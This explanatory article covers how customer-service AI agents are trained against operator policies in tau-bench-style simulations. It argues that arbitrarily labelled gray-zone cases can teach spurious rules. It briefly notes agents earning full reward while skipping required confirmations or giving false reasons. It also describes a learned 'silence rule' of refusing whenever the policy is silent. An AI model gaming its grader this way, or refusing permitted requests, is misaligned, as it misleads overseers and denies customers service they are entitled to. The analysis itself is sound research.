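# Unintended rules learned from arbitrarily labeled gray-zone cases in agent training

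## How agents are trained to enforce an operator's policy

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and can act on their accounts: it books flights, cancels orders and pays refunds. The company that deploys the agent is its operator. The operator writes a policy, a document of rules on what the agent may do and for whom, and places it in the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation begins. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "policy" for the behavior of the model itself. That is a different thing, and "the model" is a clearer name for it.)

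Real conversations that cover hard situations are difficult to collect in bulk, so developers commonly train these agents on simulated cases. Each case has a gold action, the single action or final database state that its builder marked as correct, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. An agent therefore learns to enforce rules from both the policy's text and the pattern of gold actions. The two agree as long as the text supports exactly one action in every case.

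### One simulated conversation

Much of this research uses two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline, from *τ-bench* (2024), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It also has a policy about two pages long and thirteen tools (functions the agent can call), six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees.

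In one published case, a customer named Mia Li wants the cheapest one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving at 11 a.m. or later. Li has three bags, wants no insurance and hopes to pay with two travel certificates.

The agent asks for a user ID and the trip details, then looks up the profile. Li is a gold member with two credit cards and certificates worth 250 and 100 dollars. The agent finds two direct flights, leaving at one and six in the morning, and Li turns both down. It then finds four connecting flights, two of which leave late enough and cost 255 and 261 dollars. Li takes the cheaper one and asks to use both certificates. The policy allows only one per reservation, so the agent declines, applies the larger certificate and charges the remaining 5 dollars to a credit card. It enters three free checked bags, the allowance for a gold member in economy. The policy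 requires a yes from the customer before any change to a booking, so the agent lists the payment details and waits for Li to agree before calling the booking function. The customer model then ends the conversation.

Now a program compares the database with the one that the gold action would have produced: these two flights, this certificate, 5 dollars on this card, three bags, none of them paid for. The agent's phrasing and the order of its searches make no difference. One bag entered as paid would have sunk the attempt, and the booking software would not have prevented it, because the software leaves the baggage rule for the agent to apply. Yao and colleagues define the reward, the number that measures success, as

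$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the gold one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund.

This check is fast and objective, but it doesn't test the agent's reasons. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn full reward after skipping the required confirmation. In Li's conversation, the agent declined the second certificate and explained that the limit existed "for safety reasons". In the policy, that phrase explains a different rule, that payment methods must already be on file, and the certificate limit has no stated reason. The attempt still counted as a success. This problem especially affects refusals. When the agent should simply refuse a request, the gold state is an unchanged database,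 so a refusal matches it whatever explanation the agent gives. A transfer to a human also matches it, because the transfer tool doesn't write to the database.

The scheme also depends on each case having one right outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the customer, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the instruction until they could find no ambiguity, with more than 40 trials for each task in the shop. The ambiguity they describe was mainly in the customer's wishes, such as an unstated payment preference that would make the simulated customer answer differently from one run to the next. But repeated runs of one agent may never reveal that two careful people would read the policy itself differently.

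Several successors extend the setup. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *$\tau^2$-Bench*, added a telecom company whose simulated customers have tools of their own, so the agent must talk them through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (March 2026) added voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents, and corrected some wrong or ambiguous gold actions in the older tasks. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), the model under test has to build the customer-service agent and try it out on simulated customers. Scores have also risen. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested in June 2024, solved 35% of the airline tasks. According to Sierra, frontier models in 2026 routinely pass 80% on the first try in the airline, retail and telecom domains.

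### From gold action to training signal

Developers can also train agents in an environment that grades them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), for instance, trains agents on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench and uses the benchmark's database check as the reward. Developers use gold actions in training mainly as examples to imitate or as the basis for a reward.

Imitation goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects transcripts in which an agent reached the gold result and trains the model to reproduce them, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, write the quantity to minimize as

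$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where the $y_t$ are the tokens of the agent's reasoning and actions, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each one given everything before it. Fine-tuning on the agent's messages in Li's conversation would raise the probability of the correct booking. It would equally raise the probability of the sentence about safety reasons.

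In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, and the reward decides which of them become more likely. A widely used method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model attempts the same case $G$ times. Chance enters into every reply, so the attempts differ. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and its score, called the advantage, is that reward minus the average of the group:

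$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Training then makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) kept the subtraction but dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong.

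Suppose the model attempts Li's case four times, and a failed attempt is one that charges for a bag.

| Attempts matching the gold result | Group average | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

When all four attempts succeed, each has a reward of 1 and the average is 1, so every advantage is zero and the reward moves the model nowhere. Four failures have the same effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general result for rewards of 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the update is a contrast between the successful and the failed attempts, multiplied by

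$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

in the original version and by $\sigma^2$ in the version without the division. Either way the multiplier is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. A model that is right 90% of the time will therefore learn nothing from about 66% of its groups of four. Some developers throw such groups away: *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones.

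A case therefore shapes the model only while some of the model's attempts match the gold action and others miss it. The reason the attempts disagree doesn't affect the arithmetic. An even split produces the same multiplier whether the model makes errors about bags or alternates between two fair readings of a rule.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports much smaller gains on τ²-bench from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning with the same amount of data. But its reward came from a language model grading each attempt against a written rubric, so the comparison does not carry over directly to training that uses a database match as the reward.

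### Why the policy sits in the prompt

Operators revise their rules, and one model may serve thousands of operators. Developers therefore want an agent that applies whatever policy is in its prompt, much as a new employee would work from a handbook.

Putting the policy in the prompt makes the prompt long. Liu and colleagues estimate that policy documents take up about 35% of the input in τ-bench, and that some real ones already run to around 50,000 tokens. They study training a single policy into the model instead, leaving only a short identifier in the prompt. This cut the prompt by up to 97.3% on their own synthetic benchmark. But their baseline, plain fine-tuning, used between 1,000 and 30,000 worked transcripts and did markedly worse as the rules grew more complex. An operator who later changed a rule would also have to override what the model had memorized. For most operators, it therefore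 makes more sense to keep the policy in the prompt.

Putting a policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the agent uses it. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy and running the tasks again. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. This suggests that most of its retail successes owed little to the policy. The models are old, but it is still true that matching the gold action is weak evidence that an agent used the policy.

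*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) notes that two public training sets, APIGen-MT and Simia, both come from τ-bench's airline and retail environments. This narrowness matters. If a model sees the same two policies in thousands of cases, it can raise its reward by getting better at reading policies or by learning what tends to earn reward under those two, and the training signal is the same either way.

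### Where the gold actions come from

Writing cases by hand is slow, so the pipelines of 2025 and 2026 leave most of the work to programs and language models. For the telecom domain of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues wrote small faults, each with a repair and a test that the repair worked, and used a program to combine them into 2,285 tasks. The gold solution to each task is its sequence of repairs. They then prompted a language model to write the agent's policy from the finished tasks and solutions, and refined everything by hand. *TRACE* (2026) also uses a program, which generates an airline or retail database, a customer, and the expected tool call and answer together.

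Other pipelines get the gold action from a model's behavior. *Trajectory2Task* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a strong model explore τ²-bench's simulated environment, records its tool calls, and has a second model write a customer request that those calls would satisfy. The recorded calls and the resulting database state become the gold result. For requests the agent should refuse, the second model also supplies the reason and lists of required and forbidden actions. *EnvFactory* (2026), which covers tool use more broadly, runs several candidate solutions in a sandbox and keeps the one its evaluation step rates highest.

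A more direct method is to have a model read the policy and write the answer. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) prompts a model for a customer scenario, the desired final state and the expected tool operations, and requires the task to be solvable from the policy and tools alone. *ARGUS* (2026) also automatically turns a customer's intent into an executable gold solution and a final-state check. In *CoVe*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use constraint-based verification to produce transcripts for imitation and rewards for reinforcement learning. They have released 12,000 transcripts.

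Running a solution proves that the tools allow it, but not that the policy does. This matters most in τ-bench's airline domain, where the software does not enforce the rules on changing and cancelling flights. Wang and colleagues also use a model to check each case for realism, for missing or unnecessary actions, and for agreement between the request and the recorded calls. These checks are sensible, but a case could pass all of them even if the policy supported another action equally well.

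Gray-zone cases are easy to find. Suppose a customer of the airline in τ-bench bought a basic economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, and now wants to fly a day later. Under the policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The customer can't cancel and rebook either, because the 24-hour window has closed. But the policy also has a rule that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", as long as the customer pays the difference. So the customer proposes to upgrade to economy first and then change the flight, now with an economy ticket.

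No line of the policy covers this sequence. An agent could reason that the reservation is an economy reservation once the customer has paid for the upgrade, and that economy reservations allow flight changes. It could also reason that the ban would be pointless if customers could buy a way around it in the same conversation, and that the words "without changing the flights" are there to prevent this. Whoever builds the case has to enter one final database, with the flight either changed or unchanged.

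## Gray-zone cases and the labels they are given

A customer who proposes to upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight presents the agent with a gray-zone case: a competent reader could defend two or more actions from the policy text. Some notation makes this exact. Let $P$ be the policy and $x$ the facts of the case, which include the customer's request and the relevant database records. Let $D(P, x)$ be the set of actions that a competent reader could defend from $P$ given $x$. In a determined case, such as Mia Li's booking, the set has one member. In a gray-zone case,

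$$|D(P, x)| \geq 2.$$

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, a benchmark of product returns, use nearly the same condition, with outcomes in place of actions.

The set depends on what the operator wrote. If an airline's managers all agree that the upgrade trick is forbidden but never put this in the policy, the case stays gray for anyone who works from the text. The set also depends on who counts as competent, which no formula settles. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) offers a practical test for failed attempts. A failure belongs in the gray zone if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent, and a competent human agent could have defended the same decision. Hand-over to a human belongs to the set only where the policy permits it, because otherwise every case would be gray.

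### Five ways a policy can leave a case open

Cao checked each clause of the τ²-bench airline and retail policies for ambiguities, using AI tools to suggest candidates for human review. For each clause, Cao asked whether it covers the situation, handles edge cases, fits with the other clauses and relies on unstated assumptions. The ambiguities fall into five kinds.

| Kind | What is missing | Airline example |
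|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | Any rule for the situation | A customer can't change a basic economy flight, so the customer asks to cancel it and book the desired flight instead. |
| Silence on an edge | The boundary of a rule that covers the general topic | A customer who changes flights must name a payment method. The rule does not mention changes that cost nothing. |
| Conflicting clauses | A way to choose between two clear rules | One passage makes a covered reason a condition for cancelling with insurance. Another treats insurance only as a route to a refund. |
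| Implicit precondition | The definition of a term on which a rule depends | Customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking. The policy does not define when the clock starts, or whether exactly 24 hours counts. |
| Unclear combination | Whether a customer can use two rules in sequence | Basic economy passengers can upgrade, and economy passengers can change flights. |

The boundaries between these kinds of cases are loose. For example, the policy lets customers cancel any business flight, but it does not settle whether a flight counts as one when the customer bought an economy ticket and upgraded an hour ago. Someone could also classify this upgrade trick as a case of conflicting clauses. Similar gaps appear in several places.

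Cao's catalog has 18 entries, of which 17 count as ambiguities. The excluded entry, the passage on insurance, is the only example of conflicting clauses. Only one task depends on that passage, and Cao considers the task's gold action indefensible on any reading. Conflicting clauses are still a coherent kind of ambiguity, but the audit has no remaining example of them.

### Cases that only look gray

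A gold action can simply be wrong, meaning that it lies outside $D(P, x)$. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original τ-bench tasks by hand for *SABER* and found one in which the gold action booked seats in the names of the wrong passengers. No reading of the policy or the request supports that action. This kind of error can be fixed by correcting the label, which is impossible in a gray-zone case because there is no correct label.

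Other cases are hard, but the policy still determines the answer. An agent may need a dozen searches, a baggage table and some arithmetic to reach the right booking, and models may fail in many different ways. Disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence of a gray zone. A more informative test is to give two careful people the policy and plenty of time. They should reach the same answer if the case is only hard, but may not if it is in the gray zone.

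Unclear customer requests are a different problem because the agent can ask the customer to clarify them, whereas the customer can't explain what the airline meant by its rule on basic economy. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one example, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one matches the gold action.

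Reviewers sort the same tasks differently. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found flaws in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks: nine policy inconsistencies, eight ambiguous instructions and eight database or grading errors. They then compared their review with one by Cuadron and colleagues and two by language models. Any two of the four reviews agreed on whether a task had a flaw for between 70% and 82% of tasks, but these figures don't measure agreement on the kind of flaw. Counts of gray-zone cases may therefore vary with the reviewer.

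### What agents do in the gray zone

Cao examined 1,968 runs to see whether the 17 ambiguities affect behavior. The runs came from three 2025 models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, which had each attempted all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times. Fifteen of the ambiguities are in the airline policy, and five of these affected seven airline tasks.

| Task | Disputed point | Original gold action | Successes in 12 attempts |
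|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certificate for a delay when the customer keeps the booking | Certificate for 50 dollars | 1 |
| 27 | The same | Certificate for 150 dollars | 0 |
| 5 | Compensation for an eligible customer who hasn't clearly asked to change or cancel | No certificate | 9 |
| 13 | Cancelling and rebooking in place of a forbidden change | Hand-over, no change | 9 |
| 29 | The same | Change the flights | 5 |
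| 32 | Upgrading in order to change a basic economy flight | Upgrade, then change | 1 |
| 45 | The same | Refuse | 6 |

The models matched the gold action in 37% of attempts on the gray-zone tasks, compared with 51% on the other 43 tasks. Their results on the gray-zone tasks were also less consistent. For each model and task, Cao calculated the variance of the four results, which is 0 if they all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the gray-zone tasks and 0.068 on the rest.

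These differences are in the expected direction, but seven tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. Cao looked for affected tasks only among those with at least one failure, while the comparison group includes tasks that every model always solved. This selection alone would lower the gray-zone group's success rate and raise its variance. Some failures also had nothing to do with policy. All four of Kimi's runs on task 2 ended in tool errors or missing data before it reached the question of compensation.

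Cao argues that greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower scores on the seven tasks. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models on ordinary tasks, fell from 64.5% to 32.1%, while the other two lost only about five points each. Extra difficulty should hurt the strongest model least. The argument is reasonable, though a large part of GPT-5's loss comes from 12 straight failures on tasks 2, 27 and 29.

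The transcripts are better evidence than the averages. In one attempt at task 27, GPT-5 treated a flight change as a precondition for compensation. It changed the flights and then issued a 150-dollar certificate, which matched the gold amount. The attempt scored zero because the gold database includes the certificate but not the flight change. A more capable model would face the same problem, because better reading skills wouldn't reveal which of two defensible interpretations the label's author had in mind.

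The two retail ambiguities affected no tasks. For instance, the shop's policy leaves unclear whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software rejects the attempt, so the agent never acts on either reading. An ambiguity in the text produces a gray-zone case only if the tools allow more than one reading. Cao suspects that complex policies are harder to build into software, which would explain why the problem cases are in the airline domain, but this is a guess because there are only two domains to compare.

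Unlike the audit, which measures agreement with a gold action, DRIP-R has no gold actions, so it shows more directly what models do when a real policy leaves them a choice. Borkakoty and colleagues started from Amazon's public return policy, had GPT-4.1 list its ambiguities, and kept those that two human experts confirmed. They built 40 return tasks around these ambiguities. In one, a customer has tested a pair of headphones for about two hours and wants to return them under a policy that requires "original or unused condition" without defining it. They combined each task with 10 customer personas, and GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each handled all 400 resulting scenarios. Every conversation ended in one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a denial or a hand-over.

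All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios. In 13.3% they reached four different ones.

Borkakoty and colleagues ran 98 of the scenarios three times on each model. Two runs of the same model had the same outcome 44.7% of the time on average, ranging from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. Pairs of models from different companies matched 26.7% of the time, which is a fairer comparison than the 4.2% figure because that required four models to match. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, matched only 21.1% of the time. Models therefore do have tendencies of their own, but mostly weak ones, since for every model except GPT-4.1 a second run was more likely than not to end differently.

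Human annotators disagreed as well. For ten of the tasks, they saw only the task and the policy, and marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. Each task had several plausible outcomes, 4.1 on average, and the annotators marked identical sets for only one of the ten tasks. Their answers come close to measuring $D(P, x)$ directly, and confirm that the set is large for these tasks and that people disagree about which outcomes belong in it.

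None of these rates measures how often ambiguity arises in ordinary returns, because Borkakoty and colleagues deliberately included 35 tasks whose outcome had changed between trial runs in their final set of 40. The simulated customers' behavior also varied slightly between runs, which would have lowered agreement even with a perfectly consistent agent.

The personas also had an effect. In all four models, agents instructed to be direct denied more requests than agents instructed to be very helpful. The very helpful persona had permission to bend small rules, so this difference doesn't come purely from how agents filled gaps in the policy. Customers with neurotic or extraverted personas got slightly better outcomes relative to the company's interests, even though a return policy doesn't make refunds depend on temperament. These correlations were tiny (0.11 and 0.08).

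It may look as though the two studies disagree about consistency. Cao reports that ambiguity makes each model less consistent, while Borkakoty and colleagues stress that a model agrees with itself more than with other models. But Cao compares gray-zone tasks with other tasks, and Borkakoty and colleagues compare runs of one model with runs of another. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in a certain gray-zone case model A refuses 80% of the time and model B refuses 20% of the time. Then

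$$\text{two runs of A agree: } 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68, \qquad \text{A and B agree: } 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32.$$

Model A's decisions match each other far more often than they match B's, but their variance is still $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, more than three times the variance in a determined case that A gets right 95% of the time.

Cao's figures can be converted to the same terms. With four attempts per task, a variance of $v$ means that $8v/3$ of the pairs of attempts differ. Two attempts by the same model therefore had the same result, pass or fail, about 71% of the time on the gray-zone tasks and 82% on the others. The rates in DRIP-R are lower partly because it distinguishes seven outcomes instead of two.

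This inconsistency matters because reinforcement learning needs mixed results on a case to change the model's behavior. In 11 of Cao's 21 combinations of model and gray-zone task, the four attempts had mixed results. If these had been training cases, the reward would have pushed the model toward whatever the labeler had chosen.

### When a label is arbitrary

A label is the gold action attached to a case. The label on a gray-zone case is arbitrary if another label was defensible and neither the policy nor anything else the agent can see gives the reason for choosing this one. The reason must also have gone unrecorded, so that the next similar case could get the opposite label.

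When the policy settles a case, the gold action depends only on the policy $P$ and the facts $x$, so we can write it as $g(P, x)$. An arbitrary label also depends on some other input $h$, which makes it $g(P, x, h)$. This input might be the author's hunch, a conversation at the office, or the order in which a program tried its options. Training rewards the agent for matching $g$, but the agent sees only $P$ and $x$.

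Task 5 shows how completely $h$ can be lost. Mei Brown has a delayed business-class flight and a regular membership, and the gold outcome is that the agent offers nothing. Judging by the gold actions, the task's author looked up Brown's membership, found that it was neither silver nor gold, and checked nothing else. But under the policy, a business-class passenger is also eligible. The better reason to offer nothing is that Brown never clearly asked to change or cancel the flight. An agent that earns the reward can't tell which reason it was supposed to have.

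A label can be arbitrary even if its author had excellent reasons for it, and those reasons matter a great deal. Suppose ten customers ask to upgrade and then change their flights. If the labelers choose at random, roughly five labels will allow it. All ten will be refusals if a single annotator who dislikes workarounds writes them, or if the airline's head of customer service has weighed the lost revenue against the complaints and decided to refuse.

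With enough cases, anyone can tell labels chosen by coin flip from labels that follow the annotator's habit or the operator's decision, because the coin-flip labels contradict each other. This is difficult with few cases, since two coin flips match half the time. More cases don't help distinguish the annotator's habit from the operator's decision, because both produce the same labels. The only way to tell them apart is to find out who decided and with what authority.

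Under this definition, a label based on an operator's unwritten decision is still arbitrary, because the agent is in the same position as if the annotator had guessed. The label stops being arbitrary once the operator writes the decision into the policy. But a rule the agent learns from unwritten decisions isn't spurious, since the operator intended it.

In many training pipelines a language model writes the labels. The self-agreement rates measured in DRIP-R suggest that a single model's labels will usually fall somewhere between giving the same answer every time and spreading answers evenly over the defensible options. Such labels would be consistent enough to teach a leaning, but noisy enough that a reviewer who checks a few examples would miss it.

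### The history of four contested tasks

Several people have worked on τ-bench's airline tasks since 2024, so we can compare how they labeled the same gray-zone case.

In task 32, Ivan Rossi has a basic economy ticket from Newark to Los Angeles with a connection, and he wants a nonstop flight on the same day. He is willing to upgrade if the agent mentions that basic economy flights can't be changed. The gold action is to upgrade the reservation and then change the flight. In task 45, another customer with a basic economy ticket has a family emergency and asks for a refund, then for a later flight, then for insurance. The gold action is to refuse all three requests. The same two sentences of the policy govern both tasks, and no one had written down whether an upgrade lifts the ban on changes.

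Kimi told Rossi that the ban still applied and failed the task, although the same view would have earned full marks on task 45. GPT-5 found the upgrade route on both task 32 and task 45. It got credit for taking the route once on task 32 but lost credit for taking it on task 45.

One can invent a rule that fits both labels, namely that the agent may go along with an upgrade if the customer is willing but should not suggest it. Cao proposes adding a similar sentence to the policy. That may well be sensible, but the rule was constructed after the fact, and nothing pointed the agents that attempted these tasks to it.

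For τ³-bench, Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks without changing the policy text. The 29 include all seven tasks on Cao's list, which would happen only 1.6% of the time if the 29 were chosen at random. This gives some support to Cao's selection, though both Cao and Sierra would notice tasks that agents keep failing, whatever the cause. Sierra listed four of the seven (13, 29, 32 and 45) under a heading about preventing policy loopholes.

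Most of the revisions change what the customer asks for or will accept. Rossi, the customer in task 32, now explicitly asks for an upgrade followed by a separate change. The customer in task 45 refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, and the one in task 13 refuses to book a new flight. Cao objects that tasks 32 and 45 now have opposite answers to the question of whether an upgrade lifts the ban on changes. This criticism is fair for the original pair, but less so for the revised one. If an upgrade does lift the ban, Rossi should get the nonstop flight, and the customer in task 45 has ruled out the only way to get a change. However, the airline's answer is still recorded only in the gold action of one task and not in its policy. A new task with a customer willing to upgrade would raise the question again.

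Task 2 has divided reviewers more sharply. Noah Muller, a gold member with travel insurance, complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to offer a certificate if the customer complains of a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation", but only after the agent has made the change or cancellation. The original gold action is to issue a $50 certificate and leave the reservation as it was.

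Cao considers two readings defensible. On the strict reading, the certificate requires a change or cancellation. On the lenient one, the clause only describes what usually happens. Cuadron and colleagues consider the strict reading settled and the label an error. Kirgis and colleagues also count certificates without a change or cancellation as policy violations, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a reduced set of 26 tasks, leaves out tasks with this fault. In *PolicyBank*, which describes a memory system for learning an operator's requirements from feedback, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead treat the label as the true requirement and the text as the mistake. They suppose the airline wanted to compensate every eligible customer whose flight was delayed, and that whoever wrote the policy tied this to changes by accident.

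The strict reading fits the text much better. The best argument for the lenient reading is that the clause gives one occasion for a certificate without expressly excluding others, but by that reasoning an agent could also give certificates for lost luggage or a rude steward. Task 2 is probably closer to a mislabeled case than to a real gray-zone case. If so, Cao's count of seven is slightly too high.

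Whichever reading is right, the task now has two variants with opposite labels. In τ³-bench, Sierra made the customer unwilling to change or cancel and removed the certificate. A lenient reader would still give the certificate, so Cao can't be right that both readings lead to the same result in this version. Choi and colleagues wrote a variant in which the customer also declines to change or cancel, but its gold action is a certificate for 50 dollars. An agent that learned from one of these tasks would fail the other, although the written policy is the same in both.

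Task 44 concerns a customer who wants to cancel all future flights longer than four hours. The gold action cancels the insured ones, although the insurance covers only health and weather reasons and the customer gives neither. Cao considers this label indefensible on any reading. Choi and colleagues again treat it as what the airline requires, but they describe the requirement in two ways. In one place, insurance extends to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances". In another, the agent should accept any reason the customer gives. The label is compatible with both wordings, but a customer who no longer wants to travel could cancel only under the second.

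Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such discrepancies would ordinarily count as annotation errors, and say they are reusing them to imitate an operator whose wishes have drifted from its documents. This is a fine way to set up an experiment, but the discrepancies are not evidence of what any airline wanted, since no airline was involved. Sierra says its own team designed the policies by hand, drawing on real customer support, and wrote each scenario together with its target result. The nearest thing to an operator is therefore Sierra, which has since withdrawn the certificates in tasks 2 and 27.

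### Labels as precedent

The general idea behind PolicyBank is easier to defend than its use of these particular tasks. Nobody can write a policy that anticipates every customer. The people who run an airline know much more about how they want to treat passengers than they will ever write down, and they discover some of their preferences only when a case forces them to choose. When a supervisor makes that choice, the decision may be the only record of what the operator wants. New employees learn a great deal from such decisions, and judges look at how earlier judges applied a statute when it is unclear. Borkakoty and colleagues list precedent, frontline discretion, escalation and audits among the safeguards that human organizations have developed for ambiguous rules.

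On this view, labels on gray-zone cases are the most valuable ones in the training set, because the agent could have worked out the labels on determined cases from the policy. A developer who discards gray-zone labels because the policy doesn't settle those cases loses information that the policy doesn't contain.

A label is sometimes a better guide to what an operator wants than the policy text, even when the text is clear. Under the retail policy in τ-bench, a customer can exchange a delivered item only for a different option of the same product. In one task, an office chair arrives broken and the customer asks for another of the same chair. The original gold action was to send an identical one. Cuadron and colleagues followed the text and changed it to a different version of the chair. Choi and colleagues kept the original and inferred an exception for defective goods. A shop would be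 unlikely to refuse to replace a broken chair with the same model, so the original label probably captures what an operator would want.

The argument from precedent works if someone with the authority to speak for the operator considered the question and decided it, as when a supervisor rules on a disputed refund. It doesn't work for the tool calls a language model happened to make while exploring a simulated database, even if a later step in the pipeline turns them into a gold action. No one decided the question in that case, so the label doesn't record anyone's wishes.

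Similar cases must also be decided the same way, unless there is a reason for the difference that others can find. Legal precedent has an advantage here because judges usually publish an opinion that identifies the facts that mattered. Later judges can then tell whether a new case is relevantly similar, and a higher court can overrule a bad decision. Even so, different courts reach different conclusions from identical text, a split that Cao compares to the disagreement among models. A gold action comes with no explanation, which is why Choi and colleagues could draw two different rules from the label on task 44.

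One airline's decision to allow the upgrade trick is no evidence of what another airline wants, even if their policies are identical word for word. An agent that works for a single operator can safely learn from that operator's past decisions, at least until the operator changes its mind. This isn't safe for a model that serves thousands of operators, because training doesn't link what the model learns to the airline that made the decision.

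An airline that trains an agent for its own use on consistent rulings by its own supervisors can therefore treat the labels as its policy in practice, but a developer who trains a general-purpose agent on a simulated airline cannot. Even the airline has given its agent only the outcomes of the rulings, not the reasons for them. Suppose its supervisors refused the upgrade trick every time. They may have objected to passengers upgrading just to change a flight, or they may have thought that a ticket sold as basic economy always keeps its restrictions. A passenger who upgraded last month for the legroom and now needs to fly a day later could change flights under the first reason but not the second.

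## How arbitrary labels become an unintended rule

Airline supervisors who always refuse the upgrade trick at least have a reason, even if their agent guesses the wrong one. Arbitrary labels may have no common reason behind them, and training can still turn them into a spurious rule, a regularity that fits the labels but that the operator neither wrote nor intended. The argument for this has four premises:

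1. The determined cases are compatible with several rules.
2. The labels on gray-zone cases eliminate some of these rules.
3. Among the rules that remain, the model adopts the one that is simplest or closest to its existing habits.
4. Nothing in the training data marks that rule as an accident.

The first premise is almost a matter of logic, and the third is the least certain. The relevant experiments come from related settings. In none of them did researchers train a customer-service agent on gray-zone labels and then check which rule it learned.

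### A hundred training cases

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100 cases under τ-bench's airline policy. The policy determines the answer in 90 of them, supporting the customer's request in 45 and requiring a refusal in 45. In 15 of the refusals, the customer simply asks to change a basic economy flight. None of the other 75 determined cases mentions basic economy. In each of the ten remaining cases, which are gray-zone cases, a customer with a basic economy ticket proposes to upgrade and then change the flight, and the labeler has entered "refuse".

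At least three rules fit all 100 labels.

- **The workaround rule:** follow the policy where it settles the case, and refuse any two-step route around a restriction.
- **The silence rule:** follow the policy where it settles the case, and refuse whenever it is silent.
- **The basic-economy rule:** refuse when anyone mentions basic economy, and otherwise follow the policy.

An airline might well want the workaround rule. It probably wouldn't want the silence rule, because customers ask for many harmless things that no policy covers. The basic-economy rule breaks the policy. These differences appear only with new customers. In the table, "go ahead" means the rule gives the agent no reason to refuse.

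| New request | Workaround rule | Silence rule | Basic-economy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economy customer switches to a flight at the same price and doesn't want to name a payment method. | Go ahead | Refuse | Go ahead |
| A business-class customer wants a new destination, which the airline doesn't allow as a change, and offers to cancel and rebook. | Refuse | Refuse | Go ahead |
| A basic economy customer wants to upgrade and keep the same flights. | Go ahead | Go ahead | Refuse |
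| A customer who hated flying basic economy last year wants to book a business-class seat. | Go ahead | Go ahead | Refuse |

The 90 determined cases were equally consistent with the opposite rules, such as doing what the customer asks whenever the policy doesn't cover the request. The ten gray-zone labels, all refusals, ruled those out. A single "allow" label would have ruled out all three rules above instead.

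The simple rule "follow the policy" fits the 90 determined cases, but it gives no answer in the other ten. The reward in those ten still depends on what the agent does, so the model has to add something to the rule.

Adding determined cases can help rule out some spurious rules but not others. A single case in which a basic economy customer gets an upgrade refutes the basic-economy rule. But no determined case can separate the workaround rule from the silence rule, because both follow the policy wherever it gives an answer. Only another gray-zone label could separate them, and that label would also be arbitrary unless the operator had made a decision.

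Ordinary training data can also fit a rule that its developers didn't intend. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data, in *Chunky Post-Training*. About 250 of the training questions asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers denied the claim. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. The examples fit the intended rule of correcting false claims, but they also fit a rule of denying the claim in any question of the form "When did X invent Y?"

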